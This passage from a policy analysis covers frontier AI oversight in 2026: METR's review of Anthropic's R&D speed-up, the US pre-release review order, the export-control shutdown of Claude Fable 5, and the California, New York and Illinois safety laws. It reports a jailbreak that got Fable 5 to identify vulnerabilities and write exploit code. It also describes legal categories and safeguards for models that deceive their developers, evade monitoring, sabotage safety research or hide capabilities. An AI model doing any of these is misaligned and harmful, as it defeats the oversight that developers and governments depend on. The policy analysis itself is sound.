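| Growth when METR included other developers' models | 1.4 times | None given |
| Share of the speed-up due to AI | About 80% | Substantially uncertain |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the overall pace did double and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have improved its models at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

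The benchmark data alone would leave much room for doubt, but METR also relied on evidence that readers cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it announced for embedded evaluators in October. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and it could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

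Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is a reasonable argument against publication, since a description of how to speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was investigating. But it does not explain why a government should not see the evidence in confidence, as Kolt and colleagues had proposed for this kind of information.

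In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A subpoena would probably be slower than a standing duty to report, and each new request would need its own political support. But it would give officials the full report, which no voluntary arrangement guarantees.

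The access did let METR check a claim that the public could not. Anthropic's safety policy sets a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning threshold. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below that threshold. Brinsa describes a less certain private version of the report. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speed-up, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

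METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's February report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

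On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR had given investors and the public a reason to doubt the August statement, though the timing does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

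The investigation was a considerable success as monitoring. Within three months, a handful of people established that Anthropic was probably moving much faster than before and showed that its public account had been too reassuring. The investigation was a much less satisfactory substitute for a mandate, because Anthropic had chosen to allow it and could decline individual requests for information, and METR could not require the company to act on the result. News coverage also simplified the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced it by saying that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning well-specified tasks.

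### Britain's institute without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest government testing body of this kind, though it has no legal powers. It is part of a government department, and companies cooperate with it by choice. It also works with outside evaluators, including METR. Its budget, much larger than CAISI's, lets it offer developers expertise they may find hard to get elsewhere.

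Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The party won, and a parliamentary committee called for such a bill in September 2026, but the government had not introduced one by December. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

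Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the prime minister's office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

There is a practical case for seeking international agreement before passing a British law. Most frontier developers are American, and a company that disliked a British law could release its models in Britain late or not at all. The company would have less reason to do so if several large economies adopted similar rules. But international agreements are slow, and the institute's access will depend on the companies' goodwill until Parliament acts. Britain could reduce that dependence with a short law giving the institute a right to test frontier models before their release in Britain, and decide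 later the harder question of when to forbid a release.

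## The US voluntary pre-release review of 2026

Congress has given CAISI no more legal power over AI companies than Parliament has given the British institute. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to keep one of its models from the public for almost two weeks. It acted against Anthropic ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that let companies choose whether to submit their models for review.

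### The order of June 2

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, prompted the order. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the model could find and exploit security holes in software without human help. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that Trump planned to sign an order in May but postponed it. The May draft would have given officials 90 days to review a new model before release. Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), citing the Council on Foreign Relations, says the draft was withdrawn over fears that it would make American companies less competitive with China. Ninety days would have been a long wait by industry standards, since Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview about two months after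 announcing the original.

The final version, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to 30 days. Its text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out this procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
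2. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and White House advisers.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. The developer may give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It may also help choose those partners, who would use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

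The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model. The order does not limit the time between then and public release, so the whole process could take much longer than a month.

Officials also had to help defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to these models where appropriate. This addressed a gap, since even CISA had gone weeks without access to Mythos. But the order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse it was supposed to set up to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

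One clause bars officials from using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still restrict a model under export law.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that companies could not opt out of the designation itself. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he said the NSA decides through a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also found that developers could do little to challenge a designation, and that the order set no deadline for the government to respond to them. The designation imposes no duties under the order, so a developer could ignore it. It would matter more if customers, insurers or another agency began to treat it as a warning.

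The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although Biden's 2023 order had required companies to report on both dangers.

### How the government took Fable 5 offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) blocked much of what it could do in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the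 launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, write code showing how to exploit it. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States, so the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

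Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon's report had made the White House worry that China might gain access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic later tested how much the bypass helped an attacker. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it names could produce the same exploit. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If these results are right, the controls did little to keep this capability from China. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but the government could easily have repeated the tests on the same models. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily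 strong".

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said officials had imposed the controls reluctantly, after Anthropic did not cooperate with a reasonable request to fix the bypass, according to Traders Union's *Anthropic export curbs follow Amazon-linked warning over AI model security*. Anthropic's statement that Friday describes spoken evidence of a narrow bypass and a letter with no specific details, but does not mention such a request. Without a public record of what officials asked for, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request or did not understand it.

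Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

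Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Some of this continued existing work, but the government still ended the dispute with promises that the order gave it no right to demand.

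Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which might have helped in June. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

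Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because older models could do the same things. But the companies drafting the scale benefit from low scores, so officials would need to do some of the scoring themselves.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month before its release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met with the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company knew it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the first group to about 20, as happened on June 26.

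OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was limiting the release at the government's request. It described OpenAI's partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which is milder than Axios' account of official approval. It also said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

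OpenAI's own tests gave some reason for caution. The strongest version of the model, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that tests could not cover every way people might combine the model with other tools. In its announcement, the company did not mention any particular finding that led the government to ask for the delay.

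OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9. Altman told CNBC that the talks had been "a very productive process", Axios reported. But OpenAI had agreed to the delay two weeks after the government took a rival's best model off the market, so its agreeing is weak evidence that it thought the request was reasonable.

Other companies were also cooperating, including Google, which said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

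### The framework that few people have read

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Semafor that they finished on time (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On August 4 they presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources said various smaller companies also attended, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

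The order makes the benchmark and the threshold classified but not the framework, which officials still chose not to publish. One official said the government did not have to "broadcast" every unclassified document, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Public information about the framework comes mostly from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the reviews, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone who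 uses it, and the company must limit its own employees' access.

The limit on employees is unusual because it restricts internal deployment, which most schemes don't cover. But it would apply only near the end of development, so staff could use a model for months before the company submits it for review.

The framework leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. Chinese developers have little reason to seek American officials' approval, which is a practical reason for leaving out their models. American developers of open models, however, could have taken part.

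Excluding open-source models from the review spares their developers a process that could delay their products. However, some of these developers told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit their models or what would happen if they did, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that only big companies had read the rules. A small company planning a closed model might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms.

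A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on October 13, when Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, listed the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). No news of the framework's release had appeared by early December.

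### Is the scheme a licence in practice?

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, a case he made most fully in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Under a licensing system, the government sets a standard, decides whether each product meets it and stops the sale of those that do not. Conner argues that the administration now does all three for frontier models without a law from Congress, and that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

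The administration says the order's provisions are voluntary. In July, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These statements are compatible, because the government had formally restricted Fable 5 and had to lift the restriction, while no legal order applied to GPT-5.6. The White House's statement about OpenAI is still hard to reconcile with reports that officials approved the company's first customers one by one.

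| | Fable 5 from June 12 | GPT-5.6 | Later models under the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company legally need permission? | Yes, to serve foreign nationals | No | No |
| Did the government publish the standard? | No | No | No |
| Was there a time limit? | None announced | None announced | 30 days of access, but no deadline in the order for a government answer |
| What if the company refused? | Penalties under export law | Unclear, but export controls were possible | Unclear, but export controls remain possible |

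Conner overstates his case when he calls the controls on Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the order's ban on licensing. The ban applies only to the section of the order that contains it, and Commerce acted under a different legal power. Anthropic had also released Fable 5 without needing a licence, a week after Trump signed the order. The government's power at that stage was to withdraw a model after release, and companies had to guess when it might do so.

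After June 12, the distinction meant much less to the leading developers of closed models. A company that ignored a request to wait risked losing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order. For these companies, Conner's description is fair. It does not fit open-source developers, whom the framework does not cover, or companies with less advanced models, which appear unlikely to qualify.

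People with very different politics have reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, told Nolan that the administration's "de facto licensing regime" would probably be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything Biden did. Thierer prefers less regulation, while Conner wants Congress to write the rules.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" but does not name them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may be among them. If there were others, the government has been secretly using something very close to a licensing power.

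### Other powers that stood in for an AI law

Export controls are an imprecise way to regulate a model's safety because they limit only who may receive it. They worked as a full recall in June only because Anthropic could not identify its American users. If it had been able to, it could in principle have gone on serving them. A company with better identity checks could therefore keep selling a dangerous model to Americans, including criminals.

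The subpoena power of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is better suited to gathering evidence. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

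The FTC may be able to subpoena records that CAISI can only request. But the law it enforces prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is better suited to checking whether a company told the truth about its safeguards than to deciding whether an accurately described model is too dangerous to sell. The law might also encourage companies to promise less, because a vague safety framework is difficult to call deceptive. And the FTC usually investigates after something has gone wrong.

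The NSA reportedly relied on a request. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. In *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) writes that *The New York Times* reported the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

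It is unclear whether all the companies paused. The NSA has since disputed the reports that it asked them to pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, December 8, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI responded on December 5 with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They described no immediate threat to the public, and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and should also withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies will move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

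The companies announced no pause, but they restricted access to the research, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that they are also adding safeguards to their internal and commercial models, in line with government guidance. Restricting access is similar to confining the work to a small team, so the companies may have done part of what the NSA reportedly wanted.

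Voluntary information-sharing worked well in this case. Companies with no obvious duty to report it told the government something important that was not in any public announcement. The NSA employs some of the few people able to check such mathematics. On December 2 the agency publicly urged a move to post-quantum encryption, before any known attack had used the weaknesses. VandeHei calls the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking".

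The reported request to pause is harder to defend as a safeguard. If officials believed that continuing the research could endanger the world's encryption, they needed to know whether every company had stopped, and a private request gave them no power to find out. If they were less alarmed, they had a weaker case for interrupting defensive research. A pause by American companies also would not bind anyone else. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), which supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research.

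### What companies and the public lose

Informal pressure has some advantages for companies. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days and OpenAI waited 13 days, while a formal appeal might have taken months. Officials and engineers could also discuss a weakness without publishing it.

In exchange, companies lose the ability to plan. OpenAI had access to the White House and a month of talks, but the terms of its release still surprised it. A start-up without those contacts would have even less idea what to expect. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two weeks later, it called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

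The June controls may also discourage people from reporting problems. Amazon's researchers found a bypass, and within days a model used around the world was offline. A company that finds a similar weakness in its own model now has a reason to describe it vaguely or keep it quiet. Unpredictable punishment could discourage rigorous testing as much as a reporting requirement might, but unlike a requirement, it wouldn't guarantee the government any reports.

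The organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair security holes also lost it for two weeks because of the recall, and some of Anthropic's international partners were still waiting for access at the end of June. Officials may have thought the danger they had in mind justified this loss, but nobody outside the government can compare the two.

Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out favouritism. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so some people suspected that the controls were retaliation. Conner acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He also imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a company while its competitor releases a product. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the public would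 be unlikely to find out if it did.

It is reasonable to keep the NSA's test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass a published test and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. But without revealing the questions, the government could still publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can object. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

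Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have taken Fable 5 offline on a Friday evening, but it would have had to explain to a judge what the model could do that Kimi K2.7 could not.

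## State laws that require disclosure: California, New York and Illinois

While federal officials relied on requests and export controls, three states passed laws requiring disclosure from frontier developers. California's SB 53, which followed an attempt at a stricter law, took effect in January 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. All three concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

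### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Owners of computing clusters would have had to check whether their customers planned to train such a model.

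Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He asked for better evidence and objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, while a large model would face strict rules even when it performed basic tasks. But he also wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (veto message, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, 2025).

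Newsom asked three academics to lead an expert group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which governments would draw on what developers know about their models but have independent parties check it. It took no position on any particular bill, but favoured outside evaluations, whistleblower protections, a system for reporting harm and requirements to publish safety information.

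Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's two lead writers, had earlier argued for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. The report defines evidence broadly enough to include simulations and comparisons with other industries. It notes that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. It also found that evidence of some risks had grown since the veto. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

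Wiener's second bill, SB 53, put many of these recommendations into legal form, and legislators then narrowed it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, earlier version | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test, besides computing power | Training cost above $100 million | Annual revenue above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Independent audits | Yes | From 2030 | None |
| Who could change the law's scope | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
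| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The earlier version would also have required companies to publish their risk assessments for internal models. According to the committee's analysis, the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the resulting bill and told legislators that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

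Dropping the audits was the most important change, because they were the bill's main means of verification. The state can still punish false reports, but it needs another way to discover them.

### What SB 53 requires

A company counts as a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large frontier developer" and has several more duties.

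A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its model weights, uses outside testers and manages the models it runs internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

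The company decides what its framework says. It may change the framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer only has to give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The report can come out on the same day as the model, so it gives officials no time to prepare.

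Officials get an earlier view of risk from internal use through the quarterly summaries that large developers send in confidence to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Developers submit them through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A company may choose another "reasonable schedule" instead of reporting every three months. Officials receive the company's summary of its assessment, but SB 53 gives them no right to the underlying test data or the model.

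Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents, which the law divides into four categories:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that leads to someone's death or injury
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- a "loss of control" over a model that kills or injures someone
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

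Only the last category covers a warning sign before anyone is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody was injured. An earlier version of the bill defined some categories more broadly and would have come closer to the near-miss reporting that Kolt and colleagues proposed.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute, published by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public-records requests but lets the state pass them to the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary. The first is due in January 2027, a year after the law took effect, and until then the public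 has no official count of incidents.

Employees who report a serious danger have legal protection even if their company has broken no law. This follows the expert report, which observed that a company could violate its own safety policy without doing anything illegal. But the protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so it doesn't protect outside testers and auditors, who might be the first to notice a problem.

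The attorney general enforces the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. A fine of that size would matter little to a leading developer, though it might care about a public finding that it had broken a safety law.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for about a month when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework.

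That framework required special safeguards for models in this category, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

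Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

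The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, which left the dispute unresolved in public.

To win a case like this, the state would have to show what OpenAI's framework meant and that the company had not followed it. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made in good faith if it was reasonable at the time. The committee's summary gives no such excuse for failing to follow a framework, so that charge may be easier to prove. But if a court accepted OpenAI's reading of its framework, it could not decide that a model this good at hacking should have had the safeguards anyway. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", then be honest about it and stick to it.

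California's law is still an improvement on the voluntary commitments. Before 2026, a company that quietly ignored its own framework faced no specific penalty in the state. Now it must follow the framework or publicly change it and give a reason. But like the FTC's ban on deceptive practices, the law may encourage vaguer promises, and a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes.

### What New York and Illinois add

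The New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the scope and substance of the three laws "very similar", apart from the audits in Illinois. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will also affect AI governance elsewhere.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher when the legislature passed it in 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that cut the fines and brought it closer to SB 53. The amended law still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

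| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

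Illinois includes the audit requirement that California's legislators removed. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, sets out how the audits would work. The auditor must have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

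The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied, explains any material departure and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state also receives a redacted copy, so the auditor may see evidence that officials do not.

An auditor could have helped resolve the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by reading OpenAI's internal tests of autonomy and judging whether they supported the company's claim. But audits are annual, so that judgment might have come months after the release. The auditor would also have used OpenAI's own framework as the standard, even where it was ambiguous.

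Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification. Few organisations can do these audits yet. The act requires "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not for the safety of frontier models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives potential auditors about a year and a half to prepare.

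### Models below the threshold

SB 53 and the Illinois act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than this, and many with considerably fewer. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026).

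Illinois counts later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, as well as the original run. This broader count would not bring them back into scope, because Anthropic's figures already include those stages, according to a clarification by its co-founder Sam McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

The effect on a company depends on its largest model. Training a single model above the threshold makes it a frontier developer, but the duties to publish a transparency report and to report incidents apply only to the models that are themselves above it. The safety framework has to cover only those models too. Suppose three companies have each released ten models, and each has enough revenue to count as large:

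| Computation used in training | Covered with a threshold of 10²⁶ | Covered with a threshold of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| One model at 2 × 10²⁶, nine at 5 × 10²⁵ | The company and one model | The company and all ten models |
| Ten models at 5 × 10²⁵ | Nothing | The company and all ten models |
| Ten models at 8 × 10²⁴ | Nothing | Nothing |

Anthropic is probably in the position of the first company. A commenter on backslashN's post noted that "most" doesn't rule out Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, Anthropic must have a framework, but the framework can leave out most of its 2026 models. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so the public still depends on voluntary disclosure for models below the threshold, as it did before the law. The second company is a greater concern because it could build models as capable as Anthropic's without having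 to report anything to California, including a death caused by one of them.

Officials cannot easily tell which developers SB 53 covers, because developers usually keep the amount of computation they use for training secret and the law does not require them to report it. Outsiders overestimated Anthropic's figures until the company corrected them. Each developer therefore decides for itself whether its models are covered.

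This failure was foreseeable. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws based on training computation assume that bigger training runs are the main source of better models. While that was true, regulators could find the most capable models by tracking chips and electricity. Caputo expected the link between training computation and capability to weaken as companies turned to other methods, such as giving a model more time to reason about each question. The California report recommended that officials be able to change the threshold or replace computation with another measure. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 could miss dangerous smaller models applies equally to the law he signed a year later.

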